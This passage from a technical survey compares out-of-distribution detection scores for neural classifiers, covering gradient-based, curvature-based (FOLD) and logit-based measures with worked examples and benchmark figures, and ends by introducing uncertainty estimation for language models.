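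Adding 3 to each logit in the second column reverses the order in the all-ones row, lowering the second entry from 1.27 to 0.11, even though the softmax probabilities stay the same. Lee and AlRegib's detector can handle either order because it is trained. They measure the squared gradient length separately for each set of weights in the network and feed these numbers to a small classifier, which learns from both familiar and unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the detector distinguished house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 99.8%, but its training data included other house numbers. When Huang and colleagues trained it on random noise instead, its FPR95 was 15 points worse than GradNorm's.

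### GradNorm as a product of two simpler scores

GradNorm adds up the absolute derivatives for all the last-layer weights. With $C$ classes, the KL divergence from the uniform label is $-\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \ln p_c$ minus a constant. By the softmax derivatives given earlier, a rise in $z_j$ changes the log probabilities at an average rate of $\frac{1}{C} - p_j$, so the divergence changes at the rate $p_j - \frac{1}{C}$. The sum over all the weights therefore splits into two factors:

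$$\sum_{i,j}\left|h_i\left(p_j - \tfrac{1}{C}\right)\right| = \left(\sum_i |h_i|\right)\left(\sum_j \left|p_j - \tfrac{1}{C}\right|\right).$$

The first factor is the size of the features, and the second is how far the probabilities are from an even split. For the photograph in the cat, dog and fox example, these are 1.5 and 0.66, so GradNorm is about 1.0. A forward pass computes both factors, so GradNorm doesn't require backpropagation.

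Huang and colleagues derive this product and argue that it explains why GradNorm works. On an ImageNet network, the average AUROC over four sets of unfamiliar images was 74.7% for the feature factor alone, 81.7% for the probability factor alone, and 86.3% for the product. Using the gradients of every layer lowered the average to 81.1%.

Both factors usually grow far from the training data, however, which makes an input look more familiar. In the two-weight example, where the features are the inputs themselves, GradNorm is 1.9 for both A at (4, 0) and B at (0, 4). It rises to 6.0 if B moves to (0, 12), so the detector would accept this distant point most readily of the three.

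### Testing the scores without gradients

Igoe and colleagues tested whether gradients add anything to the two factors. They took networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or house numbers and tested each on the other two datasets, which gave six pairs. They also devised another gradient score, ExGrad, which is the average length of the gradient of a label's log probability, with each label weighted by the network's predicted probability for it.

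ExGrad also splits into two factors at the last layer. If the label is $k$, the absolute derivatives with respect to the logits add up to $2(1-p_k)$, half from class $k$ and half from the other classes. Averaging over the labels gives

$$2\left(\sum_i |h_i|\right)\sum_k p_k(1-p_k).$$

The table gives the average AUROC over the six small pairs and over four sets of unfamiliar images for an ImageNet network. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits.

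| Score | Six small pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from an even split (GradNorm's probability factor) | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$ (ExGrad's probability factor) | 93.3% | 79.9% |
| Largest softmax probability | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Energy | 91.0% | 82.7% |
| ExGrad, last layer | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| GradNorm, last layer | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| Feature size times energy | 89.6% | 87.9% |

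On the small pairs, the best gradient score was ExGrad over all layers, at 92.6%, slightly below the two probability factors. These gaps are small compared with the variation between pairs, and plain softmax confidence did about as well as either factor. On ImageNet, feature size helped a lot, but the best score in the table needed no gradients.

ExGrad has a particular problem. Familiar inputs tend to have larger features but a smaller $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$, so its two factors partly cancel. The trace of the Fisher matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, has the same problem. At the last layer it equals

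$$\left(\sum_i h_i^2\right)\sum_k p_k(1-p_k),$$

which is the average squared gradient length under the network's own probabilities. Igoe and colleagues included this score too, and it reached 91.9% on the small pairs. Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, report that the trace is higher on unfamiliar inputs and likewise connect it to feature size and output uncertainty. They discuss the limits of multiplying the two and develop a theory for scores that add them instead.

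One of the other scores in the comparison should not work. Igoe and colleagues averaged the gradients over the predicted probabilities and then took the norm of the average. In exact arithmetic, that average is zero for every input, because $\sum_k p_k \nabla \ln p_k = \sum_k \nabla p_k$ and the probabilities always add up to 1. Yet the score had an AUROC of 72.5% over all layers and 74.1% at the last layer, presumably because of numerical errors that differ between datasets. These datasets are apparently so easy to tell apart that a good result on them is weak evidence about why a score works.

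The results also depend heavily on the network. In Igoe and colleagues' test, GradNorm scored 99.5% at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), an updated version of the benchmark, reports only 57.6% for GradNorm on a group of far-OOD datasets that includes house numbers, compared with 90.7% for softmax confidence. On near-OOD images, GradNorm scored 54.9% and softmax confidence 88.0%. With ImageNet as the familiar data, GradNorm did better than softmax confidence on far-OOD images (90.3% against 85.2%) but worse on near-OOD images (73.0% against 76.0%).

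Igoe and colleagues' results refute the claim that GradNorm and similar detectors need gradients, but they don't settle whether sensitivity is useful when measured relative to the training data, as Sharma and colleagues do with SCOD. *GradPCA* (2025) similarly distinguishes methods that model the structure of familiar data from those that use only gradient norms or patterns. GradNorm can't distinguish A at (4, 0) from B at (0, 4), because neither of its factors includes the covariance of the plausible weights.

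### Slope and required change

Lee and AlRegib interpret the gradient as a measure of how much the network would have to change to represent an input. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network trained on the digits 0 and 6. That network has learned curves but not straight lines, so it should need a larger change to represent a 1 than a network that has also seen a 7.

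Igoe and colleagues objected that fitting one image doesn't require any new features, since the network only has to change its output at that point. They therefore added one familiar training example per class to the loss, so that the weights would have to fit the new image and the familiar ones together. If missing features explained the result, gradients from the whole network should have detected unfamiliar inputs better than those from the last layer. The whole-network gradients did much worse, with an average AUROC of 78.7% against 92.5% for the last layer.

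This is good evidence against the explanation as a description of existing detectors, but the test still uses the length of a gradient, which measures the slope of the loss rather than the distance to its minimum. If the loss along one weight is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(w-w^*)^2$, the slope is $\lambda(w-w^*)$. With a slope of 10, the weight has to move by 0.1 to reach the minimum if the curvature $\lambda$ is 100, but by 10 if the curvature is 1. Estimating the required change therefore requires dividing the slope by the curvature. The Laplace approximation does something similar with the curvature of the training loss, which is why it can separate A from B when their gradients are equally long.

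### Curvature measured on the new inputs

Curvature can also be measured on the unfamiliar inputs themselves, and such measurements led to FOLD, a detector from 2026. The table gives the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to all the network's weights, averaged over the datasets in each group. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Training images | Familiar | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
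|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| ImageNet-200 | 549 | 942 | 1,627 |
| ImageNet | 702 | 1,170 | 1,972 |

On average, the loss is most sharply curved on the far-OOD images, but the curvature varies widely among them. For the CIFAR-10 network, it was 6,978 on house numbers and 1,710 on photographs of places, both of which count as far-OOD. The increase from near-OOD to far-OOD is less informative for ImageNet, because the benchmark assigns images to the two groups partly by how hard they are to detect.

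Unfamiliar images have no correct label, so the choice of loss matters here as well. The theoretical analysis behind FOLD avoids labels by differentiating the energy. Cross-entropy is the energy minus the logit of the labelled class, so the two losses have closely related Hessians. With $J$ again the Jacobian of the logits, either loss gives

$$H = J^{\top}\left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\right)J + \sum_k r_k \nabla^2 z_k,$$

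where $r_k$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_k$. The first term needs no label. In the second term, $r_k$ is $p_k$ for the energy. For cross-entropy it is $p_k - 1$ for the labelled class and $p_k$ for the others, so an arbitrary label could change the curvature of the full network.

### The feature Hessian

Computing the full Hessian for every new input would be slow, so FOLD uses the Hessian with respect to the last-layer features $h$. Each logit is a linear function of these features, $z_k = w_k^{\top}h + b_k$, where $w_k$ holds the weights of class $k$. The second derivatives of the logits are therefore zero, and only the first term remains. With the vectors $w_k$ as the columns of $W$,

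$$\nabla_h^2 L = W\left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\right)W^{\top}.$$

This is the same for the energy and for cross-entropy with any label. FOLD's score, before a normalisation step, is its trace:

$$\operatorname{Tr}\left(\nabla_h^2 L\right) = \sum_k p_k\,\|w_k - \bar w\|^2, \qquad \bar w = \sum_k p_k w_k.$$

The trace measures how widely the weight vectors of the likely classes are spread. In the cat, dog and fox example, the weight vectors are (1, 2), (0, 2) and (1, −2). An even split between cat and dog gives a trace of 0.25, and an even split between cat and fox gives 4, because the cat and fox vectors are much farther apart. The trace of $\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$ alone, which is ExGrad's probability factor, is 0.5 in both cases.

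This extra information makes no difference with two classes, because the trace is $p(1-p)\,\|w_1-w_2\|^2$, a constant times the saturation factor, so it ranks inputs exactly as softmax confidence does. With more classes it can help. In FOLD's tests, replacing the logit Hessian with the feature Hessian left the AUROC at 92.5% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 81.3% to 81.9% on CIFAR-100, from 86.4% to 88.7% on ImageNet-200 and from 84.1% to 85.7% on ImageNet.

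The feature Hessian also suggests why the full network's curvature is higher on unfamiliar images. Because the last-layer weights are fixed, the feature Hessian depends on the input only through the predicted probabilities. Yet on CIFAR-10 its trace was 7.3 times as large for near-OOD images as for familiar ones, close to the 7.2-fold increase in the trace of the full Hessian. On ImageNet, both traces rose by a factor of about 1.7 for near-OOD images and 2.3 for far-OOD ones. Much of the increase in the full network's curvature may therefore come from less confident predictions rather than from logits that depend more strongly on the weights.

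If so, the pattern should weaken where the network is confident about unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-100, the average trace of the feature Hessian rose from 0.55 for familiar images to 1.39 for near-OOD images, then fell to 1.26 for far-OOD images.

A theorem accompanying FOLD makes the dependence on confidence explicit. It considers two classes whose features follow normal distributions centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with a shared covariance. Unfamiliar features have the same covariance, but their centres are rotated and rescaled. The expected trace is larger for unfamiliar inputs if their average logit is no farther from zero than that of familiar inputs. The proof relies on $p(1-p)$ being largest at a logit of zero. Moving the centres outwards without rotating them violates the condition and reverses the result. The theorem therefore does not cover the distant, confidently classified inputs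 that Hein and colleagues studied.

### Normalising the features

FOLD tries to reduce saturation by shrinking large feature vectors before it computes the probabilities and the trace:

$$\tilde h = \frac{h}{\|h\|^{\alpha}}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

Apart from the offsets $b_k$, this is temperature scaling with a temperature of $\|h\|^{\alpha}$ for each input. When the features grow in proportion to a scale factor $r$, the gaps between the logits grow like $r^{1-\alpha}$. They still grow without limit unless $\alpha = 1$, so partial normalisation delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. Applying the method to the two-weight example gives these values of $p(1-p)$, to which FOLD's score is proportional:

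| Input | No normalisation | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (4, 0) | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.197 |
| B, at (0, 4) | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.197 |
| B moved to (0, 12) | 0.000006 | 0.0007 | 0.197 |

Full normalisation stops the score from falling with distance but doesn't make it rise. A and B still get the same score when they are equally far from the origin, because normalisation adds no information about which weights the training data constrained.

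Full normalisation also discards the size of the features, which can be useful information. The best $\alpha$ was close to 1 on CIFAR-10 but only about 0.2 on ImageNet. The next table gives the average AUROC for FOLD and for plain softmax confidence with the same treatment.

| Training images | Score | No normalisation | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax confidence | 89.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% |
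| CIFAR-10 | FOLD | 89.7% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | Softmax confidence | 87.4% | 88.3% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | FOLD | 87.8% | 88.7% | 62.2% |

Most of FOLD's advantage over ordinary softmax confidence comes from the normalisation. Once both scores use it, curvature adds less than half a percentage point at the best setting on either dataset.

FOLD had an average AUROC of 87.2% over four image benchmarks, 0.9 points above the best earlier method, and its FPR95 of 42.4% tied with the best earlier result. A version that also clips unusually large features, a technique from an older detector, had larger gains of 1.6 points in AUROC and 2.3 points in FPR95. Both versions used a separate set of unfamiliar images to choose $\alpha$. An automatic version needs no unfamiliar images because it makes artificial examples by removing the logit of the correct class from familiar images, but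 its average AUROC of 86.2% and FPR95 of 43.7% were slightly worse than the best earlier results.

### Feature gradients and parameter contributions

Differentiating a logit instead of a probability avoids the saturation factor. In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) take the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to features late in the network. They report that these gradients are larger and more scattered on images of house numbers than on familiar CIFAR-10 images. The choice of layer matters because, at the input to the final linear layer, this gradient is the weight vector $w_k$ for every input that the network assigns to class $k$. Any difference in gradients within a class must come from nonlinear layers between the chosen features and the output.

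One detector uses the gradient to find the most sensitive 5% of features and sets them to zero. It then estimates the new logits with a first-order approximation and computes their energy. The idea is that confidence on an unfamiliar input often relies on a few accidental activations, whereas confidence on a familiar input draws on many features. Compared with the ordinary energy score, this lowered FPR95 from 26.6% to 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.5% to 23.2% on CIFAR-100. These results support removing sensitive features, but they don't show how well gradient size would work as a score by itself.

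Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define a weight's contribution as the change in the logit when that weight is set to zero. At the last layer, this is the weight times its feature, $W_{ij}h_i$, whereas the derivative of the logit with respect to the weight is $h_i$. A few contributions dominated the predictions of the networks they studied, so an unfamiliar input could produce a confident answer by activating just a few features.

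They therefore capped every contribution during both training and testing. The cap gives each logit an upper limit, so the energy can't grow indefinitely as an input moves away from the data. But negative contributions have no lower limit, so the gaps between logits can still grow and the softmax can still saturate. With the energy score, the cap raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC from 87.6% to 91.6% on near-OOD images and from 91.2% to 94.6% on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-200, far-OOD AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.5%, and near-OOD AUROC stayed at 82.5%.

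## Using the raw logits from a single pass

The cheapest detectors use only the logits that the classifier computes anyway. The maximum-logit score is the largest logit, and the energy score is

$$E = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

For both scores, a high value suggests a familiar input. (Some papers define energy with the opposite sign.) A third score compares the input's whole list of logits with those of the training images by measuring the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image in logit space. A large distance suggests an unfamiliar input.

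Unlike softmax confidence, these scores respond to a shift common to all the logits:

| Logits | Softmax probabilities | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 2 | 2.41 |
| −3, −4, −5 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | −3 | −2.59 |

The distance score responds too, since the two lists of logits are about 8.7 apart.

A single pass gives the logits but not their variance across the plausible weights. Inputs A at (4, 0) and B at (0, 4) both have a logit of 4, so any score computed from the logits alone is the same for both, although the standard deviation of B's logit is 20 times that of A's. Moving B to (0, 12) raises its logit to 12, and the maximum-logit and energy scores then rank it as more familiar than either A or the original B. The distance score could flag B at (0, 12) if training logits stay near 4, but it would still miss B at (0, 4).

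### What the level adds to the probabilities

The logarithm of a softmax probability is $\ln p_k = z_k - E$. Averaging over the $K$ classes and rearranging gives

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln p_k.$$

The second term depends only on the probabilities, so the mean logit is the only information the energy adds to the full list of probabilities. Both rows in the table above have a mean log-probability of −1.41, so their energies differ only because their mean logits are 1 and −4. The maximum logit equals $E + \ln p_{\max}$, so it adds no information beyond the energy and the probabilities.

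The mean logit helps only if it differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and ordinary training tends to keep it near zero for both. Let $h$ be the features entering the last layer and $w_k$ the weights of class $k$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $w_k$ is $(p_k - y_k)h$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The probabilities $p_k$ and the labels $y_k$ each sum to 1 over the classes, so the gradients sum to zero. For the photograph labelled "cat", the factors $p_k - y_k$ are −0.335 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox, which sum to zero.

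Without weight decay, plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the class weights at its random starting value. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) show in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that this also holds with momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next. Weight decay shrinks the sum, and the loss has no gradient in that direction to counteract the shrinkage. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies the sum by 0.99995, so less than 1% of it remains after 100,000 steps.

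Measurements on trained image classifiers fit this account fairly well. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found small offsets $b_k$ and class weight vectors of similar length $c$, with the cosine of the angle between any two close to $-1/(K-1)$. The squared length of the sum of such vectors is

$$Kc^2 + K(K-1)\,c^2\left(\frac{-1}{K-1}\right) = 0.$$

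The mean logit is then close to zero for every input. The fit is looser with many classes, because related classes, such as dog breeds, have somewhat similar weights.

If the mean logit is zero, the energy is just minus the mean log-probability, and anyone with the full list of probabilities can compute it. Softmax confidence differs from energy because it keeps only the top probability. These two cases have the same confidence and a mean logit of zero:

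| Softmax probabilities | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 66.5%, 33.4%, 0.1% | 2.40 | 2.80 |

The energy is higher in the second row because the network gives one class a probability near zero. The smallest probabilities also remain informative after the top one saturates. With two classes and a gap of 20 or 40 between the logits, the top probability rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, but the other is about $2\times10^{-9}$ for the smaller gap and $4\times10^{-18}$ for the larger, and the energy is 10 or 20 respectively.

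*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) approximates the energy, when the logits lie close together, as $\ln K$ plus the mean logit plus half the variance of the logits across the classes. That variance comes from a single pass and measures how far apart the class scores are, not how much the logits vary across plausible weights.

### When the mean logit can move

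Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so the steps for different classes no longer sum to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained small language models, in which every token of the vocabulary is a class. With standard Adam, the length of the mean class vector was 63% to 82% of the average length of the class vectors. With a variant that uses the same scaling for every class, it was at most 3%.

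*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that rounding can also break the cancellation. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct logit leads the others by about 16, its gradient rounds to exactly zero while the tiny gradients of the other classes remain nonzero. The mean class vector then drifts opposite to the average features. In long training runs without weight decay, even the correct-class logits on training examples became strongly negative. A detector that treats high logits as a sign of familiarity could then rank inputs backwards.

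Vision-language models also have nothing that holds the mean logit near zero. They classify a photograph by comparing it with the text of each class name, so they have no last layer trained on those classes. De la Jara and colleagues compared seven detectors on 17 sets of familiar images. With 200 bird species as the familiar classes, FPR95 was 23% for a softmax-based score and 2% for the maximum logit. On ImageNet, the softmax-based score did better. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one familiar dataset, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence of a good result on another.

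Even when the mean logit can change, it may not help detect out-of-distribution inputs. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers that use a separate sigmoid for each class because a photograph can contain several objects. On two datasets, the mean logit had AUROCs of 47.9% and 55.5%, close to guessing, while the maximum logit reached 90.9% and 90.3%.

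### Small training sets

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah compared these scores on small convolutional networks trained on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits. They also compared them on larger networks that were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

In each setting, Raina and Schmah trained an ordinary network and a Bayesian one. The Bayesian network learns a mean and a variance for each weight and treats the weights as independent. For each image, they drew 500 sets of weights, averaged the resulting logits and computed the scores from that average. For the entropy score, they averaged the probabilities instead.

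They also devised a class-based distance score. It is the distance to the nearest class minus the average distance to the others, so an image about equally close to several classes counts as less familiar. The table gives the AUROC averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images.

| Score | MNIST, 500 images: ordinary | Bayesian | MNIST, 5,000 images: ordinary | Bayesian | CIFAR-10: ordinary | Bayesian |
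|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the probabilities | 46.8% | 85.8% | 79.4% | 95.6% | 90.5% | 91.2% |
| Maximum logit | 41.4% | 89.2% | 76.1% | 96.4% | 90.7% | 92.6% |
| Distance in logit space | 86.0% | 84.6% | 92.2% | 92.5% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| Class-based distance | 84.9% | 90.4% | 94.0% | 96.4% | 90.3% | 90.9% |

The gap was largest when the networks were trained on 500 digits and the unfamiliar images came from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 5.6% for the ordinary network and 99.9% for the Bayesian one.

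An AUROC this far below 50% means the score separates the two groups well but ranks them in the wrong order. About 94% of the time, a random Omniglot character had a higher maximum logit than a random digit. Reversing the rule would have given an AUROC of 94.4%, but a user without Omniglot examples would have had no reason to reverse it. Reversing it would also have lowered the same network's AUROC on Japanese characters from 62.8% to 37.2%.

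The ordinary network's logits contained enough information to detect Omniglot, since the distance score computed from them reached 99.1%. The maximum logit score relies on unfamiliar inputs having low logits, whereas the distance score detects logits that are unusual in any direction.

Some of the jump from 5.6% to 99.9% may come from the Bayesian training itself rather than from averaging. The two networks came from separate training runs with different methods, and the Bayesian one classified 92.6% of test digits correctly, compared with 84.2% for the ordinary one. Running the Bayesian network once with its mean weights would help separate the two effects. Averaging the logits also discards their spread, so it wouldn't distinguish A from B.

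More data and pretraining narrowed the gap. With 5,000 training digits, the ordinary network reached 59.2% on Omniglot using the maximum logit as its score. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian network's average advantage with the same score was only 1.9 points.

Logit scores did not always beat probability scores. For the ordinary MNIST networks, the maximum logit did worse on average than the entropy of the softmax probabilities at all three training sizes. When the Bayesian network was trained on 500 digits and tested with printed letters as the unfamiliar images, its maximum logit scored 79.4%, while the entropy of its averaged probabilities scored 85.7%. The plain distance score was also lower for the Bayesian network in two of the tests with 500 training digits, at 88.3% instead of 99.1% on Omniglot and 86.1% instead of 90.4% on printed letters.

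### Why softmax confidence often works

Pearce and colleagues note that softmax confidence typically has an AUROC between 75% and 99% on image benchmarks, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty usually add only 1 to 5 points. They give two reasons why softmax confidence does better than Hein and colleagues' theorem suggests it should far from the training data.

The even spacing of the class weights is one reason softmax confidence can be low on unfamiliar inputs. Confidence is low near the boundaries between classes, and even spacing enlarges this low-confidence region, so unfamiliar inputs are more likely to fall into it. To test this, Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three MNIST digits with the last-layer weights frozen in various arrangements, and used images of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. All the networks classified about 99.5% of digits correctly, but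 only those with evenly spaced or ordinary trainable weights were good at detecting that the clothing was unfamiliar.

The other reason is that a deep network filters its input for features that distinguish the training classes. Unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker features, or unusual combinations of them. Pearce and colleagues summarise both effects in a simplified formula for the top probability:

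$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\left[-\|h\|\left(\cos\theta + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)\right]}.$$

Here $\|h\|$ is the length of the feature vector and $\theta$ is its angle to the nearest class weight vector, with class weights of length 1. For ten classes, a feature length of 10 and a cosine of 0.9 give a confidence of 99.96%. Halving the length and lowering the cosine to 0.5 reduces the confidence to 70%. The maximum logit in this model, $\|h\|\cos\theta$, depends on the same two quantities, which may be why the scores often perform similarly on benchmarks.

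To test filtering more broadly, Pearce and colleagues fed about 100 million random black-and-white patterns to a network trained on 9-by-9-pixel digits. The patterns that received the highest confidence were noisy but had recognisable features of the digits.

They argue that two-dimensional plots misrepresent softmax confidence. In two dimensions, the obvious way to create an unfamiliar input is to scale up a familiar one, and the network has few features to filter. Images usually become unfamiliar in other ways, which limits how much Hein and colleagues' theorem explains about failures on ordinary images.

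Pearce and colleagues also estimated where softmax confidence loses accuracy in detecting unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. Detection based on the entropy of the softmax probabilities scored 88.4% on average. Dividing the logits by 10 to reduce saturation made no difference. Replacing the entropy with an estimate of how densely training images occupy each part of the feature space raised the average to 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point gain to inputs that land in high-confidence regions beyond the training data, or in regions where training classes overlap.

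They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to unfamiliar images whose last-layer features are nearly the same as those of familiar images. No score based only on those features or the logits can separate the two. The figure may be too high, because it also includes any error in the density estimate.

With pretrained networks, the density estimate reached almost 100% and entropy 99.5%. But the test used datasets that are easy to tell apart (satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers and bean leaves).

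### Results on image benchmarks

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using the maximum logit for classifiers with many similar classes. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes and gives most of them a logit of 0. For a familiar photograph of a dog, it gives logits of 10 to two similar breeds, so the softmax confidence is 49%. For an unfamiliar image, it gives a logit of 8 to one class, so the confidence is 75%. Softmax confidence therefore ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar. The maximum logits, 10 and 8, give the right order, and so do the energies, 10.7 and 8.3.

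The early results fit this explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues found that replacing softmax confidence with the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 85.2% to 87.2% on ImageNet, and from 76.0% to 85.8% for a network trained on 365 kinds of scene. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten fairly distinct classes, the average rose from 90.1% to 90.2%.

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), using energy helped more on CIFAR-10 when measured at a single threshold than across all thresholds. Energy lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised the AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. The AUROC fell on textures and house numbers.

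"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that energy is a better score than softmax confidence because it is theoretically aligned with how probable an input is. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this alignment, since adding a different constant to each input's logits changes their energies but not the loss. The paper also describes a way to train the energy directly, using a large collection of unfamiliar images. This reduced the average FPR95 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for an earlier method that trained the softmax output on unfamiliar images.

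In results from 2026, whether logit scores outperform softmax confidence depends heavily on the network. In the ImageNet tests in *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026), energy raised the average AUROC over softmax confidence from 82.7% to 87.5% for a DenseNet-121 and from 80.7% to 86.3% for a MobileNet-v2, but lowered it from 82.5% to 75.6% for an EfficientNet-b0. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports a larger drop for a ConvNeXt-B, from 80.3% with softmax confidence to 57.4% with energy; the maximum logit reached 73.7%. For a ResNet-18 and a MobileNetV3-L, both logit scores improved on softmax confidence by 2 to 3 points.

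These drops may occur because the mean logit varies between inputs. For an image with one logit of 8 and 999 logits of 0, raising the 999 small logits to 1 lowers the confidence from 75% to 52% but raises the energy from 8.3 to 8.6, which would indicate a more familiar image. This wouldn't fully explain the ConvNeXt-B result, because the maximum logit also did worse there, and it stays at 8 in this example.

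All these scores are far from reliable at detection on a harder benchmark. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which the original annotators had labelled as an electric ray. The table gives the AUROC for eight networks, with the best of 21 detectors in the last column.

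| Network | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 71.8% | 71.8% | 71.5% | 74.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 71.7% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 73.7% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 80.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 73.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% | 83.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.5% | 78.6% | 78.3% | 81.4% |
| DINOv2-g | 75.7% | 77.3% | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| EVA02-L | 74.4% | 72.0% | 68.9% | 84.2% |
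| DINOv3-7B | 75.3% | 79.4% | 79.2% | 81.0% |

The maximum logit beat softmax confidence on only three of the eight networks, and energy was always slightly worse than the maximum logit. On seven networks, the best detector used the last-layer features instead of the logits. Most of these detectors were versions of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the class averages relative to the spread of the training features.

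The ranking depends on the metric. Energy had a lower FPR95 than softmax confidence on every network except ResNet50. On EVA02-L, for example, energy's FPR95 was 67.2% and softmax confidence's was 70.5%, even though energy had the lower AUROC.

The lowest FPR95 among all combinations of the eight networks and 21 detectors was 64.4%. The best detector for EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO, an earlier benchmark of hand-checked images.

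Rozumnyi and colleagues got the best results on the new images with vision-language models and extra class names. They used a language model to list close relatives of each ImageNet class, and rejected images that matched those names too well. This lowered FPR95 to about 51%. When the list included the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the same model reached 6%, so its image features distinguished most of them from the familiar classes.

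## Applying these measures to language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words or pieces of words into which it splits text. It computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, and a softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. An answer of 20 tokens therefore takes 20 classifications, each of which depends on the ones before it.

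### From token probabilities to whole answers

Unlike a photograph, which usually has one right label, a sentence often has several good continuations, and a language model divides the probability among them. A low token probability can therefore mean either that the model lacks the relevant knowledge or that several answers are good. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA-2 to name a US president. The top candidate, "Barack", had a probability of only 0.377, because the model could also have named other presidents. When they asked about the future of the universe, for which the model had learned only one hypothesis, the top candidate's probability was very high.

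The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Twenty tokens at 90% each give 12%, so a long answer looks doubtful just because it is long. Averaging the log probabilities removes this effect but can hide a low probability on an important token, such as a name or a date. An answer with 19 tokens at 99% and one at 10% averages 88% per token, only slightly less than an answer with every token at 90%.

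Different wordings of the same answer also split its probability. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". A popular remedy, semantic entropy, samples several answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. If three of five equally likely answers name Paris and two name Lyon, the entropy is 0.67. If all five agree, it is zero. But a model can repeat the same mistake, as Liang and colleagues illustrate with a small Qwen model whose sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result.

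"Far from the training data" is hard to define for a model trained on much of the web, especially as users rarely know what that text contained. Most researchers therefore test whether an uncertainty score can detect wrong answers rather than unfamiliar questions. The AUROC in these tests is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Researchers who study unfamiliar inputs usually fine-tune a model on one subject and test it on another.

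### Treating logits as evidence

Ma and colleagues argue that normalising logits into probabilities destroys the information needed to tell whether a model has learned several suitable answers or none. In their view, a suitable token's logit rises during training as evidence for it accumulates. Several high logits therefore indicate that the model has learned more than one answer, and several low ones that it has learned none, even if the probabilities are identical.

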